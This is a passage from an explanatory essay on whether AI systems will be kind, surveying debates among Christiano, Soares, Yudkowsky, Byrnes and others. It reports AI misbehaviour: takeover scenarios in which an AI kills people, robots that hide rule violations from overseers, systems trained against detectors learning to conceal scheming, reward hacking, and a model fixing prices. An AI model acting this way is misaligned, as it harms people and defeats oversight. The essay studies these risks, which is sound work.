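Turner's version of the argument doesn't need a target, because the dog owner cares about the dog whether or not anything in the brain was "aiming" for this. And human conduct can be surprising compared with a prediction made in advance, as in the lost-wallet study, where people behaved better than economists had forecast.

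### AI systems that learn more like brains

Byrnes doubts that parents do much to make their children kind, and thinks "AI is easy to control" conflates two explanations of where kindness comes from. One is that innate drives make people want to help others, fit in and imitate those they admire. The other is that parents and society gradually shape children with rewards and punishments. Byrnes mostly believes the first. Parents can certainly ruin a child by neglect, but Byrnes finds it nearly as odd to say that they shape children into kind adults as to say that they shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts.

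If that is correct, the important part of the human example is the innate reward function. Byrnes guesses that the part responsible for compassion and the like would take a few hundred lines of code, and says that nobody knows what they are. Training on human ratings doesn't supply them, because ratings capture roughly what adults prefer rather than the innate drives. An adult's sense of humor, for instance, has little in common with whatever innate circuit makes a baby laugh. Byrnes allows that ratings might still be a good guide to adult preferences, but in that case optimists should argue for ratings directly, without appealing to innate drives.

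Byrnes also objects that the essay describes language models and might not apply to future AI. Some researchers are trying to build AI that learns more like a brain, through reinforcement learning that never stops. Byrnes can't make sense of the claim that developers are the innate reward system for such a machine. A person can lie in bed, take in nothing new and work out something important about string theory, so restricting what a similar machine sees would give developers only weak control over it. People can also keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. A machine that keeps learning will also have changed since its last safety test.

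Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models. Belrose said the disputed sentence means only that developers directly update the network's circuitry, which they could also do with a brain-like system. Testers could let the system keep learning in various environments and see how it changes.

Belrose has the stronger argument about access, since a brain-like AI running on ordinary computers would be as open to editing as any other network. But developers would still need to know what to reward. Byrnes is asking what the reward function should contain, while Belrose is describing how well developers can apply one once they have it. Byrnes has since proposed one candidate for the missing drive in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*.

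### Whether caring comes free with learning

The human case shows that a learning process can produce real concern for others in minds that start without it. Whether AI systems will learn such concern without anyone building in something special depends on how the human mechanism works. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* proposes a mechanism that would give us fair reason to hope they will. A brain learns to predict its own rewards, but its early predictions are imprecise, so watching someone else eat chocolate sets off some of the same anticipation as being about to eat it yourself. If empathy were only this kind of spillover, any machine that learns to predict rewards might develop some of it without being designed to.

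A critic in the discussion argued that the empathy should fade. When you watch someone else eat chocolate, your brain predicts a reward, but you get no chocolate. After enough such errors, the brain should learn to tell watching from eating. The reply was that another mechanism may supply a real reward or punishment, perhaps after checking whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. That could well be how it works in people, but then empathy lasts because of the extra mechanism, and we would expect a machine without it to learn to stop caring.

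*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* proposes to find such mechanisms by collecting the best computational work in social neuroscience, and then to design versions of them for AI systems. Byrnes is working on much the same problem. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* accepts that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. But those machines would need good social motives, and Byrnes calls the question of what code would produce them unsolved.

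## Whether one kind species shows that kindness is common among minds

The argument from sampling does not depend on the missing code. It starts from the fact that humanity turned out at least slightly kind, however that happened. The question is then whether humanity is likely to be a rare exception among minds.

The main exchange on this question was in 2023, under Soares's blog post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argued that wanting alien minds to enjoy themselves in their own alien ways is one more human value, which other minds needn't share. People's goodwill toward an ant queen, for example, doesn't make her wish them well. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, didn't dispute this, but objected to a claim that Soares and Yudkowsky often make alongside it, that an AI in control of the world would care so little about people that it would kill them all just to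 use their atoms.

### Cows, and a millionth of the world's resources

Christiano's example is how people treat cows. People care a little about what cows want, not only about having attractive animals in the fields. They kill cows because they gain a lot from it, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano calls this "kindness", for lack of a better word, and measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on helping whatever weak beings happen to exist get what they want. Christiano thinks humanity's share is well above one part in a million, although cows get only a small fraction of the total.

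The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year. A millionth of that is about $100 million, less than some individual conservation charities spend, and a trillionth is about $100. As Christiano understands them, Soares and Yudkowsky are about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness. Humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, spend more than a million times that share, so Christiano asks what makes humans so unusual.

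Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and thinks that handing over control would probably be a mistake even if nobody died. A slightly kind AI might still kill people while fighting for control, or have a stronger wish that conflicts with human survival. The dispute is over whether that chance is around 50 percent or close to 100.

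A tiny amount of kindness could matter because sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources. Christiano guessed, in a comment on another of Soares's posts, *But why would the AI kill us?*, that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The delay would reduce what the AI eventually has by well under a billionth.

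A superintelligence won't spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines a machine that captures the Sun's whole output. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would lose it about 4.5 ten-billionths of that energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 because you ask. This is a good argument against the view that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone merely because the solar system is big. It doesn't refute Christiano's position, which adds that the machine may care a little. Someone who refuses a stranger $77 may well spend more than that on a stray cat because they care about it.

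But "caring a little" can mean setting aside a small share of one's resources or having a weak preference that larger gains outweigh. People who give a fixed small percentage of their income to charity give more dollars as they get richer. A couple who would pay $100 extra for a house with a pear tree will never own one if such houses always cost $5,000 more, even though they like pear trees. A billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy. An AI whose preference for living humans was like the couple's would take the galaxy, and only an AI that sets aside a share would leave Earth alone. People often care in the charitable way, and few would kill the inhabitants of a planet to gain a galaxy they didn't need. Christiano's figure of a millionth carries over to an AI only if its caring has the same structure, which an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would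 probably lack.

Greenblatt estimated an 85 percent chance that an AI in control would have at least a small motive to spare people. This includes motives other than kindness, such as hoping to trade with aliens who care about us. He put the chance that a small motive would fail to save people at about 20 percent, for instance because the AI was in a hurry or in a race with other AIs. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead, he arrived at a 25 percent chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average. One reader who found the framework reasonable would not go above 10 to 15 percent for the first number. These are all guesses, and the gap between 15 and 85 percent suggests that there is little evidence to base them on.

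### One kind preference among a million

Christiano expects at least a trace of kindness because human preferences are messy and numerous. The more unrelated things a mind wants, the more likely it is that one of them is kind.

Suppose a mind has a million preferences, each controlling an equal share of its resources, and each with a one-in-a-million chance of being kind. A single kind preference would then give this mind exactly a millionth of kindness. If the preferences are independent, the chance that none of them is kind is

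0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. Now suppose instead that the preferences are fully correlated, so that either all of them are kind or none is. The chance falls to one in a million. The average number of kind preferences per mind is one in both cases. With independence, most minds have one or more. With full correlation, one mind in a million is a saint and the others have no kindness at all.

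Real minds presumably fall somewhere in between. If the million preferences formed a thousand independent groups, each with identical members, the chance of any kindness would be about one in a thousand. The chance therefore depends on both how many preferences a mind has and how many separate origins they have, and a single reward function could be the origin of a great many. It depends just as much on the initial guess about how likely each preference is to be kind. If that likelihood were only one in a billion, even a million independent preferences would give a 0.1 percent chance of any kindness.

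The same arithmetic applies to cruelty. Another participant in the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trillionth of concern for the weak wouldn't also have a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in exercising arbitrary power. If cruel preferences are as rare as kind ones and independent of them, a mind with a million preferences has a 40 percent chance of having both kinds and a 23 percent chance of having kind preferences but no cruel ones. Humans seem to have both, judging by the survey in which one respondent in six wanted to make some people suffer.

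Christiano answered that the argument was directed only against indifference, and that training gives an AI much less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave people. The second point is plausible, since it's hard to see what a model would gain from spite during training, but it depends on how the AI is trained and gets no support from the number of preferences the AI has. On its own, having varied preferences makes an AI more likely to take some interest in people, who might or might not welcome it.

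### How far one case should move an estimate

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be sad but not shocked to find that only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders like us.

Take 1 percent as somebody's average guess before they have looked at any species, even our own. Two people can share that average and still learn very different amounts from discovering that humans are kind. A *beta distribution* is a standard way of spreading one's belief over every possible frequency from 0 to 100 percent. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Seeing one kind species adds 1 to *a*, so the mean becomes

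(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)

| Belief beforehand | Mean before | Mean after one kind species |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2/101, about 2% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 1.01/2, about 50% |

Someone with the first belief is already sure that kindness is rare. They put the chance that more than a tenth of species have it at about 1 in 34,000. Finding one kind species would therefore change their estimate for the others only slightly.

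The second person thinks that probably almost no species are kind, with an 87 percent chance that fewer than one in a million are. But they are far less sure of this than the first person, and they spread the remaining 13 percent thinly over all the higher frequencies. When a kind species turns up, they give much less weight to the very low frequencies, because finding one would have been very unlikely if those were correct. Every frequency from 0 to 100 percent is then about equally likely, so their average estimate jumps to about 50 percent.

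Christiano reasons more like the second person. The levels of kindness in question are too small for natural selection to have acted on them much, so nobody has a good theory of how often they should occur. He thinks we should trust even one observation more than a confident guess about the space of possible minds. In Soares's fair restatement of the position, after seeing kindness once we might start at around 50 percent for the next case, and arguments about the peculiarities of human development might lower that to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

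Neither starting belief comes from data, so we can't use the numbers to choose between them. Both beliefs are also about species, and an AI is a species only in a loose sense. To justify an estimate near zero, Yudkowsky and Soares need good reasons to think that humans are unusual and that AI systems lack whatever makes humans unusual.

### Human accidents and their counterparts in AI training

They argue from history that kindness came out of a series of accidents. On this account, expecting AI systems to be kind is like studying only living arms and then expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood. Our arms contain blood mostly because of what evolution could easily build, and a metal arm that runs on electricity can lift things without it. How well the comparison holds depends on whether anything in AI training has an effect similar to each of those accidents.

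When you see someone drop a rock on their toe, you wince. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors needed to predict their friends and rivals, and that the handiest tool for predicting another human brain was their own. When we imagine someone else's pain this way, we feel some of it ourselves. A network trained by gradient descent can't start by using itself as a model of people, because it starts out with no toes, no pain and no humanlike brain. It has to learn about people from scratch, as something unlike itself.

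This is true at the start of training, but less clearly true at the end. If the persona selection model is right, the system uses some of the same parts to represent itself and its users. Yudkowsky and Soares credit roughly this arrangement with producing empathy in primates. The overlap would help only if another's pain affected the system's choices the way a wince affects ours, and the overlap doesn't imply that it would. *Against empathy-by-default* objects, much as the critic of the chocolate example does, that brains can attach quite different feelings to similar situations.

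The second accident concerns family and allies. Relatedness and the exchange of favors can explain why helping spread, but a creature could in principle handle both by calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that aliens who were good at arithmetic before they became social might know that one neighbor shares 50 percent of their origins and another 12.5 percent, and help each accordingly. Our ancestors couldn't make such calculations, so they relied on feelings, and their feelings for friends, lovers and relatives blurred into a goodwill that can extend to anyone.

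AI systems have no relatives, but they depend on human approval. Developers keep models that people like and retrain the ones that misbehave, so treating people well is a very successful policy during training. Other policies also succeed. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares points out that a creature can win trust through a record of honesty, by being easy to read or by merging with its allies, without adopting anyone's wishes as its own. Even a creature that does adopt them must settle how many to adopt, how long to stay patient and how to deal with fakers. Training creates something like the human need for allies, but an AI won't necessarily respond to it as humans did.

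Religion and culture came later. Yudkowsky and Soares think an accurate history of how slavery mostly ended has to include Christianity. Christians believed that God had made every human being and felt obliged to tell distant peoples so, which helped the belief spread. Yudkowsky and Soares don't see evidence in the historical record that humanity would have come to value everyone equally some other way, though they would like to think so.

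AI training has its closest counterpart here, because the abolitionists' sermons and pamphlets are available as training data, together with much of what people have written since. A model can learn where that history led without living through it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues much as Pope did that if a system learns human concepts such as honesty early in training, those concepts are more likely to shape the motivations it ends up with. Soares's reply to Pope, that a system may understand people without caring about them, applies here too. Yudkowsky and Soares think that culture shaped us through the details of our brains, and that another species would have drawn different lessons from the same events.

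They also bring up the variety of human values, as a warning rather than a cause of kindness. If natural selection were an engineer who wanted a species that reliably pursued one particular outcome, that engineer would see how much people's values differ and conclude that the method was no good, because engineering is supposed to give the same result every time.

Both sides cite the variety of human goals, but they use it to support different claims. Variety makes a mind more likely to contain some trace of kindness, but less likely to want one specific thing. The two sides are also mostly talking about different kinds of variety. Christiano's argument is strongest for many wants inside a single mind, while the engineer is looking at differences between individuals produced by the same process. The engineer's worry applies directly to AI developers, who need a safe system from every training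 run, not just most of them.

### All ten causes, or any one of them

In the same exchange with Soares, Christiano discusses Yudkowsky's earlier, longer list of about ten accidents behind human kindness, and thinks it supports the opposite conclusion. If kindness has many separate sources, other species and other training processes will probably have some sources of their own, even if they have none of ours. A trait with a single strange cause would be better evidence that humans are exceptional.

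Whether we can infer from one kind species that kindness is common among minds depends on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose there are ten possible causes, and a random mind has a one-in-ten chance of having each, independently of the others. If kindness requires all ten, one mind in ten billion will be kind, but if any one is enough, about 65 percent will be.

Christiano believes that the causes mostly add up, each contributing a bit. That fits the wince, which happens even in people who have never heard a sermon about universal brotherhood. But some of the causes seem to depend on earlier ones. Preaching that all souls are equal presumably works best on listeners who can already feel for a stranger, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that feeling came from several older attachments merging. A broad, principled concern for the powerless may take many such steps, but Christiano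 is claiming only a faint concern for the creature in front of you, which may take just one. The additive view seems closer to right for that faint concern.

Christiano also lists possible sources of kindness that are specific to AI. Training rewards kindness to people, models learn to imitate people known to be kind, and everyone who deals with them expects them to appear kind. Yudkowsky expects such pressures to produce something that merely coincided with kindness during training, much as evolution gave people a love of ice cream and no objection to condoms. Christiano finds it strange to say this about AI just after explaining how seemingly weaker pressures made humans kind even outside the conditions in which they evolved. Christiano would consider it reasonable to put the chance of kindness in AI at 50 percent or somewhat lower, but not near zero.

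Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still not very intelligent, and if it had kept optimizing people after they became smart, they would eventually have become less kind. Developers, by contrast, do keep optimizing AI systems as the systems get smarter. Christiano thinks this matters only where kindness puts a system at a disadvantage in its training tasks, but he concedes that a system trained long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability will eventually stop being kind.

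The size of this concession depends on the tasks. An AI running a simulated business, like the Anthropic model that fixed prices with its rivals, would earn less if it were kind to its customers. If developers trained a model on thousands of such simulations and rewarded only profit, they would be doing just what Christiano describes. But spending a trillionth of its effort on others would reduce a model's performance too little to show up in any score. The effect of training also depends on how correlated the model's preferences are. Punishing kindness in business negotiations could weaken it everywhere if it is a single disposition, but if it is spread over many unrelated preferences, some of them may survive because no task involved them.

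### Caring about people in ways they would not want

In a second argument, Soares grants that an AI might care about people a little. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the book, describes what could follow. The AI might grant every wish that anyone makes, within some energy budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their love. It might hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes. They argue that "free people getting what they want" can mean many things, few of which we would choose.

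A small preference also coexists with stronger ones. People who want to preserve nature would still, if they had the power, probably do something about the larvae that eat other animals alive. Soares gave Christiano a similar example about fish. Soares might pay $5 for all fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that ended with the fish learning "the meaning of friendship". Soares therefore doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense at all, because they would always be tempted to improve weaker creatures according to human tastes. If this is correct, humans cannot serve as the one observed case from which to argue that kindness is common among minds.

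Christiano thinks this misdescribes ordinary people, who try something else when the person they are trying to help hates the help. They would ask the creatures what they wanted, learn that they didn't want to die, and spare them. He would expect only some utilitarians to act differently, because they aim at the greatest total good and may not give special weight to those who already exist. Another participant noted that anyone afraid of harming aliens by helping them can leave them alone. Soares was thinking of a subtler danger, in which creatures with inconsistent preferences agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers with foolish philosophies might commit to them forever if given the power.

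Christiano has the better argument about whether people would survive. Not wanting to be killed is about the plainest preference people have, and almost any attempt to find out what they want would reveal it. Soares moved somewhat towards this view during the exchange, allowing that an AI with strange goals might keep people around and warp them instead of killing them. Soares seems to have the stronger case on whether people would then live as they wish, and pets illustrate it better than fish. Many pug owners adore their dogs and would be horrified by the idea of hurting them, yet they like flat faces enough to have chosen a breed that struggles to breathe.

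An AI might also revise whatever concern for others it began with. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares imagines an AI that notices it is nice only to people it can see through its camera. It could remove the inconsistency by being nice to everyone or by dropping niceness altogether. Someone replied in the later discussion that an AI that started with any kindness would steer such revisions toward something recognizably kind. That helps if the AI recognizes kindness by the same signs we do. Otherwise it could see nothing wrong with revisions that we would find terrible.

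These scenarios mostly assume an AI that already runs the world. Carlsmith agrees that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could, and therefore wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power. Image classifiers are useful even though they don't recognize cats exactly as people do. Similarly, an AI could reliably refuse to go rogue for reasons that no human would have. The narrow target that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is the right kind of care for a ruler to have, so a system that declines to rule doesn't have to hit it. Carlsmith still thinks it is extremely dangerous to depend on alien motives in machines smarter than we are.

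### Drawing the target around the shot

The objection to Christiano is that people single out kindness after finding it in themselves, like someone who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Every evolved species has its quirks, and each might wrongly suppose that its own are common.

Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI has cause to wonder whether the AI will spare it, so our asking doesn't bias the sample toward kind species. Merciless aliens would wonder too, and they would find evidence for the opposite answer in themselves. The case would be different if people had reasoned that AI systems will probably like art because humans do. That sample would be biased, since people thought to ask about art only because they like it.

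This deals with the choice of question, but kindness can still be defined after the fact to fit what humans do. Soares could accept Christiano's defense for something simple, like granting others' wishes within a budget. The defense is weaker for doing right by others in whatever way seems reasonable to us, because our sense of what is reasonable may itself be a human quirk. The merciless aliens would want an AI to treat them well by their own standards. Humans would be evidence that an AI might do so only if they treated weaker creatures well by the creatures' standards, and their record is mixed at best. People spend vastly more on eating chickens than on protecting them. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* would give up a large fraction of their own resources to end factory farming, yet wouldn't mind a future without chickens. This person is unusually kind by Christiano's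 measure, but might not be by the standards of a chicken that cared about the future of chickens.

The same objection applies to the history that Yudkowsky and Soares tell. They began with a species that turned out kind and searched its past for the causes. Anyone who traces a trait back in that much detail will find a long series of accidents. A historian of the merciless aliens would also find accidents without which the aliens might have become kind. The accidents in human history show that few species will have become kind in the same way humans did. To estimate how many species become kind at all, one would also need to know how often other histories lead to kindness.

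## The case that human kindness depends on rewards AI systems lack

If we knew what makes an individual person kind, we could ask whether a given AI system has it, and the number of kind species would matter much less. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who is now a research fellow at Astera, thinks that kindness comes largely from a few innate rewards in the human brain. He thinks AI systems built on reinforcement learning will lack these rewards unless programmers work out how to put them in.

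### How innate rewards reach adult ideas

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and several other areas start out close to blank and learn throughout life. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few other areas contain circuits that genes specify in detail, including the brain's reward function.

But people also find abstract things rewarding or painful. Asterisk gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist you admire. You feel ashamed, although no circuit in your brainstem encodes the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that go-between circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the innate circuits are about to do. For example, babies laugh when something slightly alarming happens while they are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. An assessor learns which thoughts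 tend to come before laughter, and years later an awkward remark at dinner can make the person laugh.

Byrnes describes four social rewards that could work this way in *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) and *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025).

| | How the other person feels | How the other person feels about you |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their good opinion feels good and their bad opinion feels bad |
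| An enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying them feels good |

Some evidence supports the general picture. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built detailed instructions into those regions. A Harvard laboratory has also identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. The four rewards are much more speculative. Byrnes guesses that one group of cells marks people as friends and another marks them as enemies, and that each group inhibits the other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. As far as he knows, nobody has found either group.

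### How approval becomes pride

Suppose you are talking to a friend and she is pleased with you. That feels good, so you come to want her approval. Your brain then generalizes, and it also feels good to imagine her approval, or that of someone you admire but have never met. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day.

Approval Reward responds to thoughts as well as events. If you start planning to cheat Zoe, you may picture what she would think of you. Your reward circuits can react to that thought, so the plan feels bad immediately, even if she could never find out. According to Byrnes, this is why people want to have desires that their friends and heroes would admire, and why they take pride in following rules when nobody is looking.

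Suppose you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following a rule. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes predicts that the robot will learn to want you to notice it following rules, rather than become proud of following them. It loses nothing by breaking a rule unseen, so a robot that hides its violations gets at least as much reward as an honest one. Sam Marks's thumbs-up button example left open which kind of system would emerge. Byrnes expects the worse kind, which seems right if the robot gets many chances during training to gain something by breaking rules unseen. If it never gets such a chance, the rewards don't distinguish between the two kinds.

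Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why devious long-term plans are rare among people. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one can be motivating the choice. Byrnes thinks the motivation is the pride the student feels now, when telling friends about the plan or imagining telling them. Most people never feel that pride in the first step of a plan their friends would despise, so they don't take that step. This explanation fits everyday experience but is hard to test, because one can nearly always suppose that a person had some admirer in mind.

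Punishment is harder to explain. Fehr and Gächter's students paid to punish free riders they would probably never play with again. A commenter on *Social drives 2* argued that a desire for approval could keep the custom going but couldn't start it, since nobody would expect approval for punishing until others already did it. Byrnes answered that anger comes first. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each makes the other's evening worse, and each begins to treat the other a little like an enemy. Everyone learns that people get angry about things they dislike. After that, getting angry at a liar shows an honest friend that you value honesty too. Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out how the brain would come to treat a friend as an enemy in the first step.

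Psychologists and philosophers have independently reached related conclusions. Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, treats pride and shame as products of natural selection that help people manage how much others value them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that norms spread through approval and disapproval, which have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history. But Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the standard view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialized for norms, and proposes a cultural explanation. If Heyes is right, following norms may depend less on special rewards than Byrnes believes, and a machine might learn more of it from human culture.

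### Changing one's goals and deferring to others

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why predictions about AI can sound absurd to people who have only met other people. For example, most of us think it normal and healthy for a person's goals to change. But an agent that only wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, because it would be less likely to find a cure if it stopped wanting one. People have that reason too, but they also care about being someone their friends would admire. People whose friends admire open-mindedness will be glad their goals changed.

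Byrnes explains deference the same way. He agrees with Christiano that ordinary people would try something else if the creatures they were helping hated the help, and he attributes this to Approval Reward. A machine without that reward might fully understand that we object and treat the objection as just another obstacle.

These contrasts concern agents whose goals come from reinforcement learning or an explicit formula. Language models are different because they copy people who have Approval Reward, and Byrnes accepts that they show some of its effects. He takes no position on whether those effects would persist in much more powerful language models, since he doesn't expect language models to become that powerful.

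### The argument from imitation and search

His dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* gives a more general reason to expect ruthlessness. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the few that work. Byrnes knows of only two plausible explanations. A system can imitate people who already know what to do, or it can be a consequentialist agent that searches for ways to bring about the future it wants. Imitators aren't ruthless by default, because most of the people they copy aren't. But Byrnes thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people have already worked out, so companies that want superintelligence will eventually turn to search. Whether they add search to language models or switch to another kind of AI, he expects the resulting system to be ruthless unless someone invents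 a way to prevent it.

Some readers doubted that these were the only two options. One pointed out that people learn a lot by being surprised, which is neither copying nor pursuing a goal. Another suggested letting a model think at length and then training it on its best thoughts, or linking many models together with ordinary software. Byrnes replied that a model trained on its own thoughts would also learn its own mistakes, and that each round would add more. He said that with linked models, new knowledge would pile up in text that the models had never been trained to understand.

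A bigger difficulty is that today's systems already combine imitation and search. Byrnes says that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to pretraining, and cites research that plays down what reinforcement learning adds. This is hard to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which finds that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from computation at the time of use. Even if imitation and search are the only two sources of ability, a system that combines them might get many of its abilities from search while keeping motives it learned by imitation.

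### How far imitation can go

Byrnes thinks imitation is limited mainly because people keep learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model may have been trained on Joe's writing from before and after he spent a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes thinks the model can imitate Joe at either point, but can't imitate how he learned well enough to learn a subject nobody has invented yet.

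To test this, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world inside and leaving them there for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no human help. He thinks language models as we know them could not make the kind of progress people made between 30,000 BC and today, inventing new fields and then further fields based on those.

A smaller version of the test appears in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Developers would train a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks and ask it to extend the subject. Byrnes predicts it would fail. A network processes its text in a fixed number of steps before producing each new word. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and how to multiply them, which Byrnes thinks takes more steps than the network has. Taking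 notes wouldn't help, because the notes would be as hard to understand as the textbooks. A student changes as she reads the same books, so after a few weeks she can understand them.

One participant replied that a model can write down a conclusion and start from it when producing the next word, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the experiment, so the disagreement is still open. Updating the model's connections as it learns can also get around the limit, but Byrnes says the improvement then comes from whatever process chooses the updates rather than from imitation.

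AI systems have done a lot of new mathematics since then. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Later that month, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). So AI systems trained on human writing can settle questions that human experts had left open. The optimist in the dialogue says that even leading experts usually go just one little step beyond what others have done, and that language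 models can do this too, which now looks like an understatement.

Byrnes doesn't seem to have responded publicly to these results. Before they appeared, he said that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models were not producing useful new conceptual frameworks. In July 2026, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. A mathematician then told Fortune (2026) that one could check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

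None of these proofs is the kind of progress that Byrnes's sealed-box test requires. The models had learned existing mathematics from people, and people also supplied the problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Even a person who could prove a great theorem might fail the test. To pass, a system would have to decide for itself which ideas were worth keeping, learn them, build a new field on them and continue for centuries without drifting into nonsense.

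The proofs do make the test less important for safety. One participant in the discussion of continual learning argued that AI research has so much easy progress left that a model could automate it without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Such a system could change the world, or build its own successor, without passing Byrnes's test.

### Whether search has to be ruthless

Byrnes calls search algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". If a programmer rewards a system when a person is happy, the system searches for whatever makes happiness most likely, which might be forcibly drugging the person. If the programmer punishes lying, the system learns to avoid getting caught lying. People who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became popular often saw this kind of behavior. The tomato-watering agent with the bucket over its head is a mild example.

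Humans are an obvious counterexample, since they built a civilization by searching for ways to reach their goals. Byrnes answers that evolution gave humans social rewards to prevent ruthlessness, and that AI programmers will have to do something comparable. He thinks a solution "probably exists" but isn't certain, because growing up in a human body among other people might turn out to be necessary.

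One commenter suspected that kindness needed no special circuit, because our ancestors were good at detecting false friends and actually caring was the easiest way to seem caring. On this view, developers could put AI systems under the same pressure with better tools, since they can watch everything a system does, rerun its choices and look inside it. Byrnes doubts that pretending is hard, since we can follow the plot of a television series and gossip about the actors moments later. He thinks lying tires most people emotionally, not intellectually. If developers did find a scheming system and retrained it the same way as before, they would get another one, and training it against their own detector would teach it to hide its thoughts.

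Both are partly right. A system that is caught scheming often enough will score worse than one that doesn't scheme, even if pretending is easy for it. But this holds only while overseers can still detect the scheming, and the commenter agreed that we would be in trouble if systems became smarter while the checks on them stayed the same.

Byrnes also said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a language model had so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning became unreadable, but it still behaved decently. He might also be confused if reinforcement learning produced answers that the base model had almost no chance of giving, even with clever sampling. The new proofs could be such answers, but confirming that would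 require measuring how likely the base model was to find them.

### Whether a human-like system can stay human-like

The most hopeful reply to Byrnes is that AI systems will keep learning through search but won't lose the character they started with. A commenter on the dialogue gave better than even odds that developers could keep a language model decent by continuing to train its character as it learns. People interpret new experiences in light of values they already have, set smaller goals that fit those values, and often notice when success at a small goal has gone against a larger one. An AI system that began with a good character could check its own learning in the same way.

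Byrnes thinks the influence of pretraining will fade. A system that develops new ideas needs some test of which ones are good, or its errors will accumulate. Over simulated centuries, he expects nearly everything in the system to come from that test, so the niceness it copied from people will be a tiny part.

This shows less than Byrnes suggests. Suppose that later learning adds 99 times as much training as the system began with, and that developers devote a twentieth of it to character. The original training would then be only 1 percent of the total, but character training would still be about 5 percent. Whether 5 percent is enough depends on how strongly the other 94 percent rewards bad behavior. It also depends on who judges the system's character. If people do, the system may learn to look good to them, like the robot with the secret button. If the system judges itself, small errors in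 its values could accumulate just as errors in its knowledge would. The hopeful reply therefore needs a judge that stays reliable, and nobody in the exchange said how to get one. Researchers have begun to measure a separate question, how reinforcement learning has changed the conduct of actual language models.

### Experiments that add other agents to the reward

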